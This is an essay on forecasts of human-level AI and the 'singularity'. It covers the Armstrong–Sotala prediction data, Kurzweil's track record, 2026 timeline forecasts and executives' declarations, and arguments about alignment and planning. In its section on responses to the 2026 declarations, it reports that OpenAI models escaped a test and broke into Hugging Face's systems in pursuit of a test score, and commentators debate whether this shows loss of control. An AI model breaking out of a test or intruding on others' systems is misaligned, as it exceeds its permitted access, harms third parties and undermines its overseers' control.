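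Stuart Armstrong first converted each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median expert's answer in a survey. If a forecaster had dated only a slightly weaker machine, or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date unchanged. Some of this was guesswork. For example, "within thirty years" could be a deadline or a range, and the two readings give dates fifteen years apart.

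The 62 predictions that relied on expert authority often disagreed by fifty years or more. The most common answer was 16 to 25 years ahead, given in 21 of them and in 13 of the other 33 predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a forecaster who says "twenty years" can claim to be working on something important without much risk of being proved wrong before retirement.

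The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failures exclude any forecast made in 1970 for the year 2050. If human-level AI ever arrives, the habit of predicting it in twenty years will also have been right for one generation. Forecasts made in 2012 for 16 to 25 years ahead give dates between 2028 and 2037, when several prominent forecasters now expect very capable AI.

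Armstrong and Sotala's better reason for doubting the forecasts comes from research on expert judgement. Experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks when they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting human-level AI is predicting the date of a unique event and may wait decades to find out. The kind of work that remains also matters. Managers can estimate how long a large amount of routine engineering will take, but mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will solve a famous problem, because they can't predict when the needed insight will come.

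### An error about experts

The study also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, and it became well known for this finding. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. It did have a column for how each forecaster reached a date, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, the same as the number of supposed experts in the paper.

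The comparison had therefore grouped experts who gave no reasons with some non-experts who deferred to them, and experts who did give reasons with the public. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
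|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although each is small. Researchers who specialise in general intelligence expect it much sooner than other AI researchers do. They may know more about it, but people who think a goal is close are also more likely to spend a career on it. Fisher and Severini give another reason for caution, arguing that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society differ mainly in how they read the history of technology, which a computer scientist has no special training to judge.

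AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more thorough clean-up of the same data. The clean-up removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some predictions that the original search had missed, leaving 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for AGI researchers (13 predictions) and 2051 for other AI researchers (16 predictions).

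The same analysis found that people who volunteer a prediction in public typically give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. Someone who expects no such event for sixty years has little reason to write an article about it. Forecasts collected from books and interviews will therefore skew early, even if every forecaster is honest.

This may also explain the reputation of early AI researchers for wild optimism. All six public predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned data gave dates less than thirty years ahead. But in the one early survey, by the AI researcher Donald Michie, the median answer was fifty years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that most surveys since 2005 have had medians of twenty to forty years. Michie apparently offered no options between twenty and fifty years, so his result is imprecise,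 but his respondents don't seem to have been more optimistic than those in later surveys.

### Predicting success before one's own death

In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly, who also criticised Kurzweil's milestone chart, described a more personal source of bias. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, and that they expected the technology to arrive just in time. For a talk in 1993, she plotted the dates people had predicted for this technology against the years they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the two matched for every person. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

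The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed similar hopes about other technologies. Kelly combined their observations into the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly's own list of singularity predictions supports the law only weakly, since only half of the forecasters expected to see the event, even assuming they lived to 100. A forty-year-old who predicts something in twenty-five years also fits the law, whatever his motives.

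Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, that people expect AI at about the time they expect to die. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's estimated death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (−0.017). If people expected AI near the end of their own lives, younger forecasters would have predicted much longer waits.

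Both tests concern human-level AI, which would not by itself save anybody's life. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the bias might still affect predictions of mind uploading or the singularity, which could save lives. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 for most of 2045. He has co-written two books on health and hopes to live to see the singularity, so it is natural to suspect him of this bias. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to think that any particular step is wrong.

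### Kurzweil's scorecard

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described what life would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Few people who write about the singularity have made so many specific predictions, and those for 2009 and 2019 can now be checked. Estimates of their accuracy depend heavily on who assesses them.

| Who scored the predictions | Year predicted | Statements | Right or nearly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
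|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

People usually quote 86 per cent as the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions. *Futurist predictions* lists Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, among them. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 115 of his 147 predictions as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. He justified this by saying that his book had made predictions for decades, not exact years. Without those 12, his score is 78 per cent. He has since told AI for Good that 86 per cent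 were "correct to the year", which contradicts his report.

Kurzweil also interpreted his predictions generously. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) cites his prediction that people would "commonly" use translation software to talk by phone in different languages. He defended it by pointing to smartphone apps that had appeared at the end of 2009. He had also predicted that computers would commonly use three-dimensional chips by then, and his defence includes a forecast that one of the main types would reach 6 per cent of semiconductor sales by 2015.

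For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong instead asked volunteers to rate each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". The figures in the table combine ratings 1 and 2 as favourable, and 4 and 5 as unfavourable. They are percentages of all ratings, so they don't mean that exactly 42 per cent of the predictions came true. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which Armstrong and Sotala later wrote with Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, includes Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies.

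The volunteers could be unfair too. Some may not have known what was already on sale, and vague wording gives a hostile reader room to mark a prediction wrong. Scores also depend on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil half credit for saying that local roads would mostly stay the same. A volunteer who scored the sentence as a single prediction would probably have marked it wrong.

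Even a perfect count of correct predictions would not measure how much foresight they required. Armstrong thought 30 per cent was far better than chance because many of the statements were specific, but nobody had asked other people in 1999 to predict the same things. Kurzweil's best-known successful prediction, a world connected by computer networks, appeared in his 1990 book, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up telephone numbers and talk to strangers.

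Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were clearly less accurate than those for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 52 per cent of the ratings were "false". The most conspicuous failures were about virtual reality. Kurzweil expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether someone was physically present, and artificial touch that covered the whole body.

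Kurzweil has done best on software. He predicted in the 1980s that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* who had also graded earlier predictions observed that those about software were generally much better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition and live translation had arrived by 2020, though only recently. The wide use of neural networks would have seemed unlikely to most people in 1999.

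His record in medicine and nanotechnology is much weaker. He expected chips made of carbon nanotubes to be common by 2019, but manufacturers still used silicon. In the 1999 book he had high hopes for drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply. An imaginary interviewer from the future tells him that such treatments have ended most cancers as a major cause of death, and he replies that he had not been willing to predict that. IEEE Spectrum complained that he was suggesting the outcome while declining to predict it.

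His record gives more support to his 2029 forecast than to his 2045 one. The 2029 forecast is mainly about software, his strongest subject, whereas the merger of brains and computers he expects in 2045 depends on progress in medicine and very small devices.

Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but wrong about when. There is little evidence for moving his 2029 date to 2039, which assumes he is always about ten years early, or to 2059, which assumes everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999. A single rule for all technologies would also ignore the gap between his software predictions and the rest.

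### Current forecasts

Three recent sources offer larger and more systematic forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives forecasts from a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast, and the figures here come from its July 2026 list of questions.

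The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published its estimates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, gave his forecast in July 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
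| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
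| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, does well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a long, adversarial Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can do all the programming at a leading AI company | 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2030 (Lifland) |
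| Toby Ord | AI could take over the world if it tried, and at least doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 |

Much of the spread in dates comes from forecasters defining the event differently. An AI that does a company's programming may still be far from outperforming the best lawyers and doctors, so Kokotajlo's 2028 and the panel's 2050 could both be right. The event Ord predicts is in some ways more demanding than the panel's, yet his date is twelve years earlier, so he and the panel disagree about the speed of progress.

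The two AI Impacts questions show how much these medians depend on wording. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years. Perhaps the word "occupation" made them think of nurses and judges, or of tasks they had overlooked. A planner who quotes only one of these dates is choosing between two answers from the same group of researchers.

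The institute's dates are also conditional on the event happening before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance. If half of that 80 per cent falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40 per cent. That figure is approximate because it combines two medians, but the experts' even-odds date would still be later than 2050.

Most of the individual distributions are also very wide. Ord's 80 per cent interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred, which includes both of Kurzweil's dates and most of the others in the table. Among these forecasts, Kurzweil's 2029 is early but no longer unusual.

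Forecast dates have recently moved closer to the present instead of staying twenty years away. AI Impacts' surveys found a median of 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023 for machines that can do every task. Kokotajlo's forecast has moved much further, as the AI Futures Project reports in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November, though the first two are reconstructed from the probabilities he had given for 2040. His expected wait fell from fifty-two years to ten in under three years, so he was not simply repeating "twenty years". Such a large change also shows that the earlier estimate can have had little firm evidence behind it.

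### Too slow and too fast

There is good evidence that expert panels have been too cautious about near-term progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that results on recent benchmarks suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

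That evidence seems to justify moving the panel's 2050 date somewhat earlier, because forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated progress should expect their other forecasts to be too slow as well. It seems to give less support for a large shift, because benchmarks measure success at tasks that someone can set and mark, and much professional work is not like that. Ord makes the related point that when AI masters a benchmark, we learn little about how many abilities it still lacks.

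The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time was a year later, 2028. One of the scenario's checkable predictions was that coding agents would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems. The best models that summer scored about 75 per cent.

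In early 2026 the *AI 2027* project graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the measurable ones had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. The scenario has therefore been too fast, but not by a large factor. It was published about 33 months before the end of 2027. At 65 per cent of the pace, the same events would take about 51 months, until the middle of 2029. This assumes that progress stays at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, but the later stages depend on AI speeding up its own development, which may not happen.

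The project lengthened its forecasts after publication, then shortened them in April 2026, partly because the length of tasks that AI systems can complete was growing faster. It estimated that this length, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The project updates its forecasts quickly when new evidence appears, which is a virtue, but a plan that followed every revision would have changed direction twice within about a year.

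### If 2029 or 2045 proved right

Kurzweil has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will pass for human by 2029. He may well win. A win would be good evidence that he judged AI better than the many experts who thought him absurd, but much weaker evidence for the law of accelerating returns.

Part of the reason is the number of forecasters. Suppose thirty people each pick a different year at random from 2025 to 2054. If human-level AI arrives in that period, one of them will be exactly right. Kurzweil deserves more credit than a lucky guesser, because he published his date early and has kept to it for more than twenty years. His method would deserve credit too only if the intermediate steps had happened as he described. But computing became cheaper more slowly than his formula implied, and capable software did not come from copying the brain.

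Armstrong and Sotala suggest a useful test for this kind of model, which is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently in some way the model ignores and ask whether its prediction would still have held. If researchers had discovered the methods behind today's language models ten years later, human-level AI would probably have come later too. But the price of computation might have followed much the same curve, at least until AI companies began buying chips in huge numbers, so Kurzweil's calculation would still have given 2029. If 2029 turns out to be correct, that will therefore be due in good part to discoveries that his curve did not predict.

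By the same reasoning, a narrow miss would not discredit the method. If human-level AI arrived in 2032, Kurzweil would lose his bet, but anyone who had prepared for 2029 would be far better off than someone who had prepared for 2070.

It may be harder to agree on whether Kurzweil was right about 2045. If machines far surpass every human mind by then but nobody has connected a brain to the cloud, Vinge's singularity would have happened about fifteen years after the end of the period he predicted. Kurzweil's would not have happened, because his 2024 definition requires that connection.

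## Whether the concept is clear enough to plan with

Kurzweil and Vinge could watch the same events in 2045 and disagree about whether a singularity had happened. This matters for planning because different definitions require very different preparations.

### What each meaning recommends

If Kurzweil is right and people gradually merge with machines, planners will have many technologies to manage at once, including gene therapies, brain implants and microscopic medical robots. Each would come into use over years. Regulators could test a product, watch for harm and withdraw it if necessary, as they do with drugs, so existing institutions would do much of the work.

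Safety trials for brain enhancements might still miss the largest danger. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil, who advises a company working on brain-computer interfaces, describes putting language and purpose into machines as "a way of us expanding who we are". The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in the same collection that after too many changes the person who remains may not be the one who started, so people who enhance themselves may unknowingly end their own lives. If she is right, humanity could die out as people buy one enhancement after another, believing that each improves them. A trial would not detect these deaths, because the person who remained after the procedure would report feeling fine.

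An intelligence explosion calls for work on a much narrower problem, alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend it to have. If each system designs the next, a mistaken aim in the first could pass to all its successors before anybody had time to correct it. Researchers would therefore need to solve alignment before the process began, and rules for brain implants would make little difference. A technical solution would still leave open the political question that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asks in Fortune's collection, "aligned to whose values?"

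Vinge's definition of the singularity seems to leave nothing to plan for, because nobody can prepare for a world that no human can foresee. The usual reply is that people can still plan for the period before the transition. Vinge gave a version of this reply in 1993, when he wrote that people could not prevent the singularity but had "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He urged more research on linking people with computers, which he thought was an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone.

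Parents plan in this way for lives they will not see. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has compared the company's document describing Claude's intended character to a letter from a dead parent, "sealed until adulthood". A parent writing such a letter can't foresee the child's circumstances but knows something about what helps young adults.

The reply fails against the strong claim that the future is absolutely unpredictable, because we could not then know that one set of initial conditions was better than another, and the letter would be useless. Anyone who prepares at all has already rejected that claim. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, seems to hold a weaker one. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* reports that he thinks nobody can predict with certainty what will follow AGI. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports his view that society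 has only a few years left to prepare for it. The two views are compatible, since people can improve the odds without being certain of the outcome.

### Kurzweil, Joy and Vinge on the dangers

People who expect similar technologies can also want opposite responses to them. In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He had talked with Kurzweil, taken his forecasts seriously and found them frightening. Only large governments could build nuclear weapons, because the materials were scarce and the work expensive. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would mostly require knowledge, and that their products could copy themselves, as an engineered germ does when it spreads. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant ending the pursuit of the most dangerous kinds of knowledge,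 with inspections to enforce the ban and an oath for scientists.

Kurzweil acknowledged the dangers. Joy reported that he gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which is compatible with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil argued that giving up whole fields would deny treatment to millions of people with cancer and other diseases. He thought that only a totalitarian state could enforce the ban, and that even then the work would continue in secret among the least responsible people, while everyone else lost the means to build defences. He preferred narrow bans, such as one on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and much more spending on such defences.

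In practice he and Joy agreed more than this suggests. In October 2005 they co-wrote an article in the *New York Times* condemning the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, which they considered a recipe for a weapon.

Kurzweil's case for defence is reasonable for diseases, because the research that makes a germ more dangerous can also help someone make a vaccine. It is much weaker for superintelligence. He conceded in the same book that no purely technical safeguard would work, since a greater intelligence would always find a way around a lesser one's measures. His remedy was to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge now, in the hope that machines that grew out of our society would share its values. But a machine could learn everything about our values without adopting any of them. Kurzweil can accept such a weak safeguard because he expects people to merge with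 the machines, so someone who doubts that they will has no reason to accept it.

Vinge also thought bans would fail, but because of competition. He argued that each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country forbidding it would only ensure that somebody else developed it first. He didn't expect anyone to keep a superhuman machine confined for long either. The legal scholar John McGinnis added in 2010 that inspectors would struggle to verify a ban on AGI, because AI research is easy to hide and has many harmless uses. He recommended making safe AI advance faster than other kinds.

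These disagreements are about whether governments can enforce a ban and whether defence can keep up with attack. Agreeing on a definition of the singularity would not have resolved either one.

### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several prominent people in the AI industry said that the singularity had begun, or nearly had. "We're at the foothills of the singularity," Hassabis said at the end of Google's developer conference on 19 May. He chose the wording deliberately, and in an interview a few hours later, reported in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, he said he understood the word to mean "the era that we're in". The two remarks don't quite fit together, because "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead, not already under way.

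His expectations are clearer than his definition. He told Axios that AGI could arrive within four years, and La Gaceta reports that he expects very fast but incremental improvement, with no single day when superintelligence arrives. He also proposed a test for AGI in which researchers would give a model only what people knew in 1901 and see whether it could make the discoveries Einstein published in 1905, such as special relativity.

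Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July. He did not define the term in the post, and he had been making similar remarks for years, including one in January. In a post on 31 August, he predicted that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). So in July he can hardly have meant that machines already surpassed people at every kind of intellectual work.

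Altman made his remark on a podcast released on 25 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "We’re now, like, in the singularity" and reports that he called this the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about over lunch "in a very not-serious way". The reporter, rather than Altman, explains the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself.

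Altman had written more carefully a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The essay goes on to forecast what AI and robots would do over the next two years, so he was evidently not using "event horizon" in Vinge's sense of a limit to foresight. Harsh Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that Altman also described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said this was different from an AI system updating its own code completely autonomously. In 2025, at least, he meant that AI was helping people to build better AI.

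Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest explanation in *Import AI 477*, the text of his lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He defined the singularity as a time when AI systems speed up science and technology so drastically that people struggle to keep up. He said the year had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. AI systems had proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

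Clark quoted Vinge's 1993 essay in support, but Vinge set a higher standard, because he thought a singularity required superhuman minds. In Clark's examples, AI extends or speeds up human research and supplies some of the core insights. He called them the "first signs" that AI may be capable of science at the frontier, and told his audience to expect the general acceleration "in the coming years". Writing more code is also a poor measure of progress, since a month earlier Anthropic itself had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development.

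### The responses

Most of the researchers Business Insider asked about Altman's remark disagreed with him. Shivam reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, didn't think even Altman believed it. Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which would be an odd forecast from someone who thought machines were already improving themselves without help. Russell's point is effective against a claim about Good's intelligence explosion but doesn't apply to Clark's broader claim about science.

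Nick Bostrom was less dismissive. He compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, according to the fuller account in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* A traveller who crosses the event horizon can never return but notices nothing unusual at the time. Bostrom saw "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought that today's systems could not keep learning. He likened working with one to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

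Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives had said what they meant. The complaint was fair as applied to Musk and to Altman's podcast remark, but Hassabis had offered an interpretation, and Clark's lecture came later. Marcus then tried several definitions himself and found that none had been met. He argued that people have not merged with machines, can still see some way into the future, and can still switch AI systems off, though he thinks greed is the main reason they don't. Good's definition requires a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, but Marcus had listed ten hard tasks for a bet about AI, and by his count current systems could do at most two.

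Marcus is right to test the claim against each definition separately, and he makes a good case on merger and on Good's machine. Loss of control is harder to judge. James Barrat, who writes about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman and cited the Hugging Face break-in as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus used the same incident to argue the opposite, because a human had started the test and OpenAI had left out its usual safeguards. Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the attacker over several days. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said the model had throughout pursued the goal it was given, the test score, and had not chosen one of its own.

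Barrat and Marcus could accept all of these facts and still disagree about whether the system was out of control. Barrat uses the term when a system does serious harm that nobody intended, while Marcus also requires that people be unable to stop it. Under either definition, someone responsible for preventing the next break-in needs to deal with unintended harm now and worry about systems that people can't stop.

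### What observation would settle the dispute

No single observation could settle whether the singularity has begun, because the speakers are making different claims. Each claim would need its own test.

| Claim | Observation that would support it | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is greatly speeding up science as a whole | For several years, results across many fields grow much faster than spending and staff | Impressive individual results, especially in mathematics |
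| AI improvement has become self-reinforcing | Progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or chips | AI does part of the research, but people still supervise it |
| People are merging with machines | Many people think partly with artificial neurons linked to their brains | None |
| The future has become unpredictable | Forecasters with good records start to do no better than chance | Forecasters have underestimated AI, but in a consistent direction |
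| AI is beyond human control | Developers try to stop a system and cannot | Models have escaped from a test, but Marcus says people can still switch AI off |

Some definitions are too loose to test. If the singularity is "the era that we're in", no evidence could count against it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution. That definition could apply to the 1980s, when engineers were already using computers to design faster chips.

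The pace of new releases is not clearly a better test. Shivam cites figures compiled by Forbes, in which Anthropic took 444 days to get from one leading model to the next, then 186, then 73. On Kurzweil's milestone chart, gaps that shrink by a steady factor produce a singularity. If Anthropic's gaps had kept shrinking at the same rate, the next would have been about 30 days, but the average for 2026 was roughly 60. Companies also choose when to call something a new model, so the dates partly reflect marketing.

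Declarations that an intelligence explosion has begun are also partly forecasts, so better measurements of 2026 alone could not confirm them. The year will count as the start only if later progress keeps accelerating. Similarly, nobody in 1770 could have known that the Industrial Revolution was under way, because a few decades of new machines might have led to nothing more. Bostrom's comparison to a black hole fits, since the position of the event horizon also depends on what falls in afterwards.

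Planners can act without knowing whether we are in the singularity. The Week quotes the technology executive Robert Szczerba, who saw no evidence of a runaway cycle but thought that businesses should already know what their systems can do without supervision. They should also decide what evidence would show autonomy growing faster than their controls. Both questions are easier to answer than whether the singularity has begun, and people can use the answers to decide what to do next.

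### Why risk researchers changed their terms

Bostrom had stopped using the word long before these declarations. Early in *Superintelligence* (2014), he explained that writers had used "singularity" in too many senses and that it had acquired "techno-utopian connotations", most of them irrelevant to his argument. He wrote about superintelligence and the intelligence explosion instead.

His vocabulary separates questions that the older word combines. A planner can ask whether machines will far surpass people, how long the transition from human-level machines will take, and whether one project will gain enough of a lead to dominate the rest. Someone might be confident about the first and have no idea about the second. A planner can ask all three without assuming that the result will be good, that people will merge with machines, or that computer prices will follow a curve.

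The newer terms have also become vague with use. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived. Two months later, Hassabis still thought it was some years away. Replacing "singularity" with "AGI" helps only if the speaker also says what the system must be able to do.

A plan hardly needs the word "singularity", as the statement that more than 1,100 AI researchers signed in July shows. According to Shivam, they asked governments to prepare ways of slowing the development of the most advanced AI, for use if automated AI research began to compound faster than institutions could track. A government would still have to decide how to measure this, but it would know what to monitor and what to build.

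Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to bring the singularity about sooner. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be benevolent, and delay seemed terrible when some 150,000 people were dying every day. Within about eight months he had begun to doubt that intelligence guaranteed benevolence, and he turned to the problem of making such a machine safe. This change in his beliefs about machines' motives reversed his plan, even though his idea of the singularity had barely changed.

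In December 2012 Kurzweil's Singularity University acquired the Singularity Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. As part of the deal, the institute promised to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The new name suited its growing focus on mathematical research, but the deal was the immediate cause. The name change is therefore weaker evidence that researchers had found the concept inadequate than Bostrom's explanation is.

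### The comparison with religion

Bostrom also disliked the word's "almost millenarian" aura. Millenarianism is the belief that a sudden transformation will soon replace the present order with a perfect age, and critics have often accused singularity enthusiasts of it. The best-known jibe, "the Rapture for nerds", comes from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod.

The sociologist James Hughes used the comparison to make an argument about risk in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. Hughes was sympathetic to radical technology and did not claim that its dangers were imaginary. He argued that secular movements can share habits with religious ones that distort people's judgement of risks. Excessive optimism leads some believers to neglect the dangers, and excessive pessimism leads others to neglect the chances of avoiding them. Some do nothing because they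 think the outcome is inevitable, while others come to believe that they, or a small group like them, have a unique role in saving the world.

Each habit would damage a plan. A funder who thinks the singularity is bound to go well will spend too little on safety, and one who thinks catastrophe is certain will reject measures that would only halve the risk. A small team convinced that it alone can build a safe superintelligence may cut corners to finish first and treat regulators as obstacles. Yudkowsky's early optimism fits the first habit, and he later corrected it.

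Defenders reply that an idea's resemblance to religion does not show that it is false. In the late 1990s, some preachers treated the year 2000 computer bug as a sign of the end times, but banks still had to repair software that stored years as two digits. Nuclear war resembles the fire from heaven in many prophecies, but nuclear missiles are real. We have to examine the feedback in AI research to find out whether machines could set off an intelligence explosion, and the history of religion does not help with that.

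The reply is correct, but much of Hughes's argument still holds. If people find stories of doom and salvation attractive regardless of the evidence, the number and fervour of believers are a poor guide to whether they are right, and a planner should give more weight to arguments and measurements than to conviction. The same caution applies to people who dismiss a danger because it sounds like prophecy. Hughes thought millennial energy could be useful because it sometimes pushes slow institutions to take precautions they would otherwise put off.

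## How a forecast should change the allocation of effort

A planner who knows what to prepare for still has to decide how much effort to give each possible date. Many people start by reducing the forecast to a single year, which discards most of the information they need.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030. *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay by Toby Ord, shows that Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, though he sees only a 27 per cent chance that such AI will exist by then. He gives about a 10 per cent chance that it will arrive within a year and another 10 per cent that it will take more than 25 years. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential term: 28 per cent for the current term, 35 for the next, 13 for the one after that, and 24 for all later terms. On this forecast, somebody who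 prepared only for the next term because it is the most likely would be wrong about two times in three.

Ord thinks nearly everyone who hears "four years" takes it to mean between three and five. If the named year passes without incident, they may dismiss everyone who mentioned it. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many journalists reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction.

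Ord thinks nobody should hold a narrow forecast, since well-informed experts have disagreed for years and show no sign of stopping. Anyone with a narrow forecast must believe that peers who disagree almost never see the matter more clearly, even though they do about half the time. This argument is persuasive against confident outsiders, but less persuasive against someone with evidence that the others lack, such as unpublished results from inside an AI company.

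A wide forecast also doesn't justify a minister choosing the most convenient date. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because the experts find it credible that it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because forecasters will probably remain uncertain until shortly before the event.

### Probability times leverage

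The alternative is to divide effort among timelines, weighting each by its probability times its leverage. Leverage is how much good a given amount of work does if that timeline turns out to be correct.

How to turn those weights into shares of effort depends on how quickly returns diminish. If they didn't diminish, all effort should go to the timeline with the highest product. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, defends this for problems of unknown difficulty. If a problem might need ten researcher-years or ten thousand, and we have little idea which, then going from 10 to 20 is about as likely to solve it as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

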